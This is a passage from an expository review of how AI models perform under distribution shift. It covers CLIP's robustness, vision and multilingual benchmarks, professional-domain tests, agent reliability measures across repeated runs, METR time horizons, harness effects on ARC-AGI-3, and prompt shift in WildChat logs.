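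Here a is accuracy and β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose ordinary classifiers with 70% and 80% accuracy on photographs get 22% and 32% on drawings. The line predicts 28% on drawings for a classifier with 76% on photographs. If that classifier gets 60% on drawings, its effective robustness is 32 points. Drawings that are hard for every model lower the whole line, so this measure largely removes the effect of the test's difficulty.

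Before 2021, classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet were usually more accurate on other kinds of images too, but only by about as much as their ImageNet accuracy predicted. CLIP was an exception, scoring 35 percentage points higher on drawings than a standard classifier that matched it on ImageNet photographs. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that CLIP also differed from earlier classifiers in its loss function, its training data and its use of captions instead of fixed labels.

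Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations separately. They used ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text, to add language without changing the pictures. They ruled out the captions, the loss function and the size of the training set as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced the ImageNet pictures with YFCC, a large and varied collection from Flickr. They concluded that the choice of training data explains most of CLIP's advantage. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* reported the same argument but still described the cause as an open question.

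If Fang and colleagues are right, CLIP's lead on drawings is weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The web contains many drawings, so they may have been common in CLIP's training data but rare in ImageNet. The lead is still useful for classifying drawings, but it gives little reason to expect the same advantage on pictures that are rare on the web.

### Mild shifts and strong shifts

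Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, asked whether a model that copes with a mild shift will also cope with a stronger one of the same kind. They added visual noise to pictures of handwritten digits in ten steps. They trained models on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve performance on unfamiliar data. For each method, they picked the three models out of 20 that did best at noise level 4, and followed them to the next levels (accuracy in per cent):

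| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

The drops in score are weak evidence of brittleness, because noisier digits are harder to read. Picking the best performers at level 4 also inflates their scores at that level. The differences between methods are more informative, since all the models were tested on the same digits. On ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling were less than half a point apart at level 4 and almost 22 points apart at level 6. CAD led Mixup by a point at level 4 but trailed it by more than 10 points at level 6. The exact gaps are uncertain, because each score is an average over three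 models whose results varied a lot at the higher levels.

Robustness to a strong shift did not guarantee robustness to a mild one. Training on very noisy digits helped with mild noise, but training on strongly rotated digits could worsen accuracy on slightly rotated ones. Training on the photographs most heavily darkened to imitate low light lowered accuracy on normal photographs.

CLIP did surprisingly badly on the noisy digits. Li and colleagues trained a new final layer on clean digits and left the rest of CLIP unchanged. On clean digits, the ResNet-50 version then matched a network trained from scratch, but at the lowest noise level it fell more than 40 points behind. They suggest that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training pictures, though they did not search the training data to check. Rotation, which they consider more common, did much less damage. Further training on slightly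 noisy digits sometimes made pretrained models much more robust, so the result applies to a pretrained model adapted by training only a new final layer, without any noisy examples.

### Two tests of vision models from 2026

It is hard to find pictures that are unfamiliar to a model trained on most of the public web, so Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, looked for unfamiliar objects within ordinary pictures. These objects do not belong to the picture's main subject or appear in an unusual form. Captions rarely mention them, so training should connect them only weakly to their names.

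To find them, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text. If one of the two models gave an object's name a low score or ranked another name above it, the object went into a moderately hard set. If both did, it went into the hard set. The pictures came from two collections of everyday scenes and two of street scenes for self-driving cars. The final test has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. For each object, one question asks whether the picture contains it and another asks whether the picture does not, so a model cannot score well by always answering "yes". The table shows accuracy in per cent:

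| Model | Ordinary items | Moderately hard | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the drops in accuracy are worse than they look. A model that could answer 30% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest would score 65%. According to the paper, accuracy declines steadily from ordinary to hard items for all models, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard items than on the moderately hard ones.

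Part of the drop in scores depends on the prompt. When prompted to work step by step, Gemini rose to 73.5% on the hard items, while GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 78.1% on the ordinary ones. It seems unlikely that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o so much worse at interpreting easy pictures. Longer answers may have caused some scoring problems, as they did in the prompt experiments that Hua and colleagues re-examined.

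Lin and colleagues describe these items as outside the training distribution, but their method selects for difficulty. A half-hidden bicycle at the edge of a street scene, for example, is hard for anyone to see. Their decision to use two scoring models also favours hard items. They tried one to four, and two gave the lowest accuracy for most of the tested models. They took this as a sign that two came closest to capturing what is unfamiliar to the models, which comes close to defining unfamiliar as whatever the models get wrong. However, replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with other scoring models changed accuracy by at most about 2 points in four tested models, so the result does not depend on using those two in particular.

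Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 vision-language models on three tasks: naming the object in a picture, marking its outline, and answering questions about it. They used three kinds of difficult picture:

- Photographs with misleading text, for instance a cat with a label that says "dog". One set has 1,000 photographs of objects with real printed or handwritten labels.
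- ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong but people name correctly about 90% of the time.
- Generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in odd circumstances, such as two green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. A search algorithm kept changing the descriptions to find ones whose pictures a classifier would get wrong.

CLIP named the animal correctly in 38.25% of the generated pictures. Robust CLIP, a version fine-tuned to resist tiny deliberate changes to the pixels, did worse than ordinary CLIP on two other sets, scoring 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with real labels. This fits the pattern Li and colleagues found with noise and rotation, where protection against one kind of change did not carry over to another. SigLIP2, a newer family of models from Google, was the most robust in nearly every test. Jia and colleagues suggest more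 varied training data as the reason, but SigLIP2 also has a different loss function, and the audit did not separate their effects.

The human score on ImageNet-A shows that the pictures are not simply too hard, but it does not show how often such pictures occur, because they were selected for fooling a model. Heatmaps of the image regions that CLIP relied on showed a shift from the object to the written label. This finding is more useful than the percentages to anyone planning to use such a model on photographs that contain signs or packaging.

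Neither test provides much evidence about the strongest models of 2026. OODBench tested GPT-4o and open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. The audit mainly tested image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, and included no leading chat assistant.

### How often a concept appears in the training data

The explanation for CLIP's robustness suggests a more general rule, that a model does better on whatever it met more often in training. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often concepts appear in the pretraining data of image-text models and compared the counts with accuracy. The relation was roughly

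$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where n is the number of occurrences, and a and b are fitted constants. Suppose a model recognises an eye disease 40% of the time after 1,000 examples, and b is 10 points. It then needs 10,000 examples to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. Steady gains in accuracy thus require exponentially more data. The formula cannot handle n = 0, and the main analysis left out concepts that never appear. In a separate check, accuracy on those was significantly lower than on the others.

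This is a correlation, and frequent concepts may also be easier to recognise. For example, recognising a dog is easier than telling two rare ferns apart. A direct test would add examples of a rare concept to the training data and keep everything else the same, but this is expensive for a large model.

*ALEE* (2026) looked for the same relation across languages by testing 14 models that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Eight of the models build on XLM-RoBERTa or reuse its tokenizer, so the researchers could estimate their exposure to each language from CC-100, a public collection of web text in many languages. Languages with more text in CC-100 tended to have better embeddings. The same pattern appeared for all the models when the researchers grouped languages by how common they are on the internet.

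Researchers do not have access to the training data of leading chat assistants, so they have to estimate roughly how much of a given kind of data a model was trained on. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a test of vocabulary in many languages, uses the number of Wikipedia documents in each language. This count leaves out books, forums and official documents, and it does not measure how much of the text a developer kept or repeated.

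### Languages with little text online

*M-GATE* (2026) tested leading models on translation, including ten languages with little text online. The table gives the normalised scores on its harder items for five of them:

| Model | Maltese | Dzongkha | Tagalog | Kinyarwanda | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
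| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The gap between Maltese and Fijian shrank from 0.47 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.30 with Claude Fable 5, and from 0.38 with GPT-5 to 0.23 with GPT-5.5. Because the test was the same, this is good evidence that better models reduce the weakness. However, results for Kinyarwanda hardly changed in either model family.

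Comparing languages within one row is riskier. Maltese has about half a million speakers, but it is an official language of the European Union, which publishes a large amount of translated text in it, so exposure in training could explain its high scores. Exposure does not easily explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both score higher in Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, than in Tagalog, which has tens of millions of speakers and far more text online. The Tagalog items may be harder, or the scoring may treat the two languages differently.

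In some other tests, strong models score only slightly lower outside English. In *DeepSEA* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in languages with little text online. On science it scored 86.5 and 86.1. Its score fell more on questions about a given passage, from 87.9 to 81.7. This would make sense if the model reasons equally well in every language but reads some less well. Small open-weight models did far worse. In the languages with little text online, Llama 3.1 8B had a translation error score of 14.8 and Qwen2.5 7B had 17.6, compared with 3.5 for the best models. In *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents, large open models matched commercial ones in well-documented languages but trailed them in the others.

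The gap between English and other languages is wider on agent tasks than on these question-and-answer tests. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) ran the same tasks in English and ten other languages. When one success in three attempts was enough, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.7% in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages, while GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% and 58.5%. Claude's gap grew from 9.1 points under this rule to 14.0 for a single attempt and 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed. Claude could usually still do the task in another language, but less reliably. Some of the gap may come from flaws in the translated tasks.

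*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of language, because it changes only the language of the text the model reads and keeps the content, question and correct answer the same. The average gap between English and 16 other languages was 0.077. With Portuguese as the baseline, the net gap was 0.016. If the two figures are on the same scale, about four fifths of the loss comes from switching away from English, and one fifth from switching to a language with less text than Portuguese. Human raters often disagreed about the quality of individual answers, but their direct comparisons of paired answers supported the direction of the effect.

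### The same models in several professions

*Xpertbench*, published in April 2026, gives leading models tasks from five professional fields and grades them against lists of criteria written for each task. *Xpertbench* (2026) reports these scores in per cent for two generations of Google's Gemini:

| Model | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
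| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 25.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 37.3 | 69.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in its best and worst fields are almost 32 points apart. The gap is at least 35 points for GPT-5.4, which scored 84.65% in finance, because the highest score by any model in engineering and science was Claude Opus 4.6's 49.58%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17 points lower in finance than in law, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than 8 points higher. Both models were given the same tasks, so a fixed difference in difficulty cannot explain the reversal. Something about the models changed, perhaps the amount of financial work in their training. Each field has only about 50 tasks on average, but the 32-point rise in finance is too large to attribute to the small sample.

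Other comparisons differ on which fields are weak. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, about 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. In Xpertbench, education was a middling field for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 scored 59.29% in it. The two benchmarks tested different models, but their tasks also differ, since *Agents' Last Exam* requires models to work with software. It is therefore hard to predict from the field alone how well a model will do a particular job. *Agents' Last Exam* suggests that, during training, models get far more practice with tools for tasks close to programming than with specialised professional work.

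In *EngiWorld* (2026), which covers six kinds of engineering software, every model scored highest in digital content creation and lowest in computer-aided manufacturing, where none exceeded 12.5. This shared pattern could mean that the manufacturing tasks are harder, or that all developers had little manufacturing data. Testing more models would not help decide between these explanations. The gaps between models also varied by field. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close in computer-aided design (45.1 and 42.6) but further apart in building modelling (35.8 and 24.5).

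Comparisons between domains can also depend on how strictly the work is scored. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests models on long professional tasks in healthcare and finance, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, but 21 of the 23 combinations of model and settings that passed any task did better in finance. When work that met 95% of the criteria also counted as a pass, the scores of the top five rose by an average factor of 2.7 in healthcare and 1.8 in finance. At those rates, a model that scored 10% in both fields under the strict rule would score 27% in healthcare and 18% in finance under the looser one. Many healthcare failures were near misses, but a near miss can still be serious if the missing item is important. For example, a discharge letter that omits only the dose of a blood thinner could harm the patient.

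The choice of scoring rule alone can change a score by almost 40 points. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% under the standard rule and 49.6% under one that requires a complete answer, on the same 615 questions. If a tester graded cardiology by the first rule and ophthalmology by the second, the model would appear much worse at ophthalmology even if it were equally good at both.

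Fields differ in difficulty, exposure and test quality, and most of these studies vary all three at once. They can therefore establish that a model scores lower in one field than in another on a given test, but not why. Some of the evidence narrows the possible causes. A human score on the same items indicates their difficulty, as with ImageNet-A. Expert review can find bad answer keys, which Ansari and colleagues showed caused most apparent errors in physics. Exposure is the hardest to check from outside, because doing so requires the training data or a second model trained on different data.

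### Whether any domain is new to a model trained on the web

A sceptic could object that these comparisons do not test unfamiliar domains, because training data drawn from most of the public web already includes ophthalmology, Fijian and foggy photographs. Lin and colleagues accept part of this objection. They gave up the usual approach of testing on unseen categories because nobody can verify which categories are missing from such models' training data. One of their sources, the COCO collection of photographs, is also a common training set for vision-language models.

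The gaps remain even though, as the objection rightly says, "in the training data" and "outside the training data" are poor labels for a web-trained model. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, accuracy on a concept that appears ten times is much closer to accuracy on an unseen concept than to accuracy on one that appears a million times. A bad translation into Fijian is no more useful to the user if the model has been trained on some Fijian. Some material is also missing from web training data altogether, including events after the data were collected, a hospital's private abbreviations, and much of the everyday work that professionals never write down.

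If a test's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have memorised some of them. Popular subjects probably have more published exam questions, so memorisation could raise scores in cardiology more than in ophthalmology and make the gap look larger than it would be on new patients. A hospital can reduce this risk by testing the model on unpublished cases from its own cardiology and ophthalmology departments. Specialists in each department can grade the model's letters alongside letters by colleagues, without knowing which are which. This also provides a human score, which most of these comparisons lack. If the doctors' letters are also worse in ophthalmology, the letters there are probably harder to write.

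## Repeated runs of AI agents

The hospital could also give its assistant tools to look up the patient's record, book the follow-up appointment and send the letter by itself. This task takes many steps, and an agent that completes it on Monday can fail on Tuesday with the same patient and instructions. Most tests of agents run each task once and report the success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this number leaves out most of what a user needs to know about reliability, and they propose separate measures for it.

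### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each complete, on average, 80% of a hospital's ten routine office tasks. The first always completes the same eight and always fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task. The hospital can give the first agent its eight tasks and leave the other two to a clerk, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

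Outcome consistency separates these cases. If an agent completes task t in a share pₜ of its runs, the variance of the result is pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is never more than 1/4. The measure compares the variance with this maximum and averages over the T tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{1/4}\right)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

For the first agent, every pₜ is 1 or 0, so every task contributes 1 and the score is 1.0. For the second, every task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, so the score is 0.36. The agents also differ when each tries every task five times. The first completes 80% of tasks at least once and the same 80% all five times. The second completes almost all tasks at least once, but only about 33% (0.8⁵) all five times.

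The formula also rewards consistent failure, so an agent can score high without being useful. A third agent that always completes the same two tasks and fails the other eight scores 1.0, but it completes only 20% of tasks five times in a row, fewer than the erratic second agent. Outcome consistency can therefore drop as an agent improves, because it starts to complete some tasks occasionally that it used to fail every time.

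Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, so luck affects the scores. With success rates estimated from five runs, the second agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.20 instead of 0.

Their first version, a preprint from February 2026, used a different formula, dividing the sample variance by p(1 − p). With five runs, that ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so four successes in five counted as no more consistent than three in five. Readers spotted a mistake in the calculation, and the later version corrects it. The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of the preprint, predates the correction.

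### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

The researchers took their four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured other properties besides average performance.

Consistency covers both the outcome and the steps an agent takes to reach it. Two measures compare the types and order of an agent's actions across runs, and a third tracks how much cost and running time vary. If an agent sometimes charges a customer before checking the stock and sometimes after, an interruption will cause different problems in different runs.

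Robustness is the agent's accuracy after a change in conditions divided by its accuracy before, with a maximum of 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before the change}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The researchers measured this ratio for reworded instructions, faults in the agent's tools and changes in the format of its data.

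Predictability is how well an agent's confidence indicates whether it has failed. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the success rate, and discrimination measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the hospital choose which letters to check.

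Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm the violation could do. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and the average severity is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

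GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors and abbreviations. The format changes resembled those a software update might bring, such as a departure time of "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

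Most models handled tool faults and format changes well, but they varied widely in how well they handled reworded instructions. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a τ-bench airline task allows only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to an entirely different web search. GAIA also requires answers to match almost exactly, so some of the loss may come from correct answers marked wrong because of their form, as happened in the prompt experiments that Hua and colleagues re-examined.

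Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it completed from those it failed, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than chance, and only modestly.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same team, reports that leaving out the faulty τ-bench tasks improved the safety and predictability scores almost universally. An agent that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

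Over about two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* gives figures for individual agents, and these are the six that rank highest for consistency, in order of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 22.0% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
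| 28.1% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 34.7% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 71.5% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 74.7% | 0.64 | 0.80 |

On average, the last two agents are almost three times as accurate as the first four, but their reliability score is only about 0.07 higher. The first four average 0.74 on reliability and 26% on accuracy, so reliability had less room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score the last two closed, which was 64% for accuracy and 28% for reliability. Their outcome consistency was no better than that of the first four.

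### How the choice of measures affects the result

The researchers chose their measures before running the experiments, so they did not pick them to produce a gap between accuracy and reliability. Several of their choices still affect the size of that gap.

The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. It leaves out safety so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. Consistency is the average of separate scores for outcomes, actions and resources, so outcome consistency is only a ninth of the total. If the erratic agent in the example became perfectly consistent in its results, its overall reliability would rise by just 0.07. A hospital would probably weight outcomes far more heavily than the order in which an agent opens two files. A public review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, makes the same general complaint and adds that correlated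 measures may count the same property twice. The Brier score, a third measure of predictability, does this because it combines calibration and discrimination by design.

Capping robustness at 1 makes random variation look like a weakness. Suppose a change has no real effect on an agent with 80% accuracy, but by chance the agent scores 76% in half of the tests and 84% in the other half. Dividing these scores by the original 80% gives ratios of 0.95 and 1.05. The cap reduces the second to 1, so the average is 0.975 instead of 1. The ratio also compares only totals, so an agent that loses three tasks and gains three others appears perfectly robust.

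The good results on tool faults are less impressive than they look. Faults affect 20% of the agent's tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software automatically retries a failed call up to three times. The retries have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.105. The agent therefore sees an error on only about 2% of its calls, and it sees none in about 65% of runs with 20 calls. Scores close to 1 also leave little room for improvement, which helps keep the overall trend flat.

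GPT-4o judged whether an agent had broken a rule and rated how serious each error was. It is much older than many of the models it judged, and people did not check its verdicts. Its instructions described errors rated 6 to 8 out of 10, such as exposing personal data, as "high" severity, but the researchers counted them as medium and gave them half weight. This relabelling partly explains the finding that most violations were low or moderate in severity.

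The selection of models probably widens the gap between accuracy and consistency. Three of the five models from 2024 are small, compared with one of the four from 2026. Small models tend to be less accurate but at least as consistent, so this mix makes the rise in accuracy look steeper and the rise in consistency flatter. The effect on overall reliability is less clear, since calibration and robustness usually improve with size. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models lack that setting and ran with their defaults, so some of their inconsistency may come from sampling.

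None of this affects the finding that agents often fail at tasks they have already completed once, a finding that depends only on repeating the runs. How far reliability lags behind accuracy is much less certain. Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their preprint's data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect that to happen because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

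### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how a model's success rate changes with the length of a task, defined as the time skilled people take to complete it. It fits a curve to the model's results on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

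The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source, gives 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success, which is at most a fifth of the horizon for 50% success.

METR's curve also gives a rough idea of what happens at higher success rates. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\log H-\log t)$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls with length. Taking H as exactly 16 hours and p = 0.8 at 3.1 hours gives β = log 4 / log(16/3.1) ≈ 0.84. The curve then reaches 95% at about half an hour and 99% at about four minutes. These last two numbers are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks in the test could change them a lot. They do show why an agent that can sometimes do two days' work may still need supervision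 on short jobs. Rabanser and colleagues think that unsupervised work with high stakes needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore best read as a lower limit, and the true ratio between the two horizons could be larger than five. The tasks cover lengths near the 80% horizon better, but that horizon comes from the same fitted curve, so it is not an independent check.

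A time horizon is an average over different tasks, so it cannot replace repeated runs of the same task. An agent that always completes the same 80% of three-hour tasks has the same 80% horizon as one with an 80% chance on each. However, if better models keep the shape of the curve and move it towards longer tasks, a fourfold increase in the 50% horizon also moves the 95% horizon from half an hour to two hours. Reliability on short tasks would then improve as models became more capable. The low outcome consistency on GAIA gives reason to doubt this, although GAIA's tasks vary in difficulty and some were still too hard for the best models.

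### One model with two harnesses

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and retries. Tests on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark showed in September 2026 that changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. The benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

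OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Buntz (2026) reported on the same day, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, that the model scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

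According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A model that has to rely on brief notes after every move can easily lose track of why a plan made sense.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the better result also cost less, at $18,817. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

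Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. Sol had also gained from a change of harness about five weeks before Astra's results came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score.

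Golikov and colleagues found the reverse when a prompt contained several problems. Reasoning about earlier problems seemed to distract models from the next one. This may be because the problems were unrelated, whereas each move in a game builds on the last. If so, the best way to manage an agent's memory depends on the task.

The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models, so its score is better for comparing them. The adapter's score is more useful to a customer who will run Astra with the same settings. Neither score shows whether the agent would do equally well on a second attempt.

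The choice of harness can also have a large effect outside games. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, with a harness based on Anthropic's Claude Code. After also correcting some grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark and accessed OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI obtained its higher ARC-AGI-3 scores through its newer Responses interface, with settings that preserve reasoning between requests. The reliability scores of OpenAI's reasoning models might therefore have been different with Responses, but nobody has measured by how much.

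In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) draw a practical rule from this kind of dependence. Test results apply to the exact configuration that produced them, and a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow requires new tests of whatever it affects. A hospital whose supplier updates the software around its agent should therefore rerun each of its own tasks several times, even if the model has not changed.

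## Records from deployed systems

A hospital can rerun its tests of a model after every update and still receive requests that none of the tests cover. Records of real use cover some of what they miss. Prompt logs show how people's requests differ from the model's training data, and failure reports describe what went wrong after a release or shortly before one.

### What happens when the users change

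WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to use their prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, researchers at Dartmouth College used WildChat to simulate a common situation, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on some users' prompts and then releases it to other users. They call the method LENS.

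They kept 479,000 English conversations and took the first prompt and the first reply from each. They divided this data into 12 equal slices by date, which they call months. They also sorted users into eight groups according to how early people had joined and how many prompts they sent per day, and chose nine cities and regions to compare, including Tokyo, Paris and California.

This gave 27 training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each, for a total of 81. Every model then answered prompts from a later month, another group or another place. Its opponent was the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target itself, the same reference point that Calderon and colleagues used for the target drop. GPT-4o compared the two answers and picked a winner or declared a tie. The table gives the average results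 for the outsider over 192 settings, in per cent:

| Difference between training and use | Lost | Won | Tied | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 | 0.54 |
| User group | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.61 |
| Place | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.05 |

The last column is MAUVE, a measure of how much two collections of text overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96.

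The loss rates average 73%, which the paper's abstract lists under "large performance drops". A loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the other answer, but not by how much. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes one model on cardiology letters and another on ophthalmology letters, and an eye specialist compares their letters for 100 eye patients. If the specialist prefers the ophthalmology model's letter 87 times because it uses the department's usual headings, the cardiology model has a loss rate of 87%, although all its letters may be good enough to send. The rate would be the same if the cardiology model's letters had lost those 87 comparisons because they contained dangerous mistakes.

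In the comparison over time, the older models lost 44% of their contests. Two equal models would each have lost about 41%, since 81.5% of the contests had a winner. The older models' disadvantage grew with the delay between their training data and the prompts. In one example, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its contests on prompts from month 7 and won about 30%. The design probably understates the effect of time, because the newer model also trained on older data. For prompts from month 5, it trained on a sample from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its data came from month 5.

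The results for groups and places are far more lopsided, and differences in general ability cannot explain them. Each group's model was tested on its own group's prompts and on those of the other seven groups, so a model that was simply better would have won on the other groups' prompts too. A larger base model did not help either. Qwen2.5-14B lost 89% of its contests on other groups' prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 88%.

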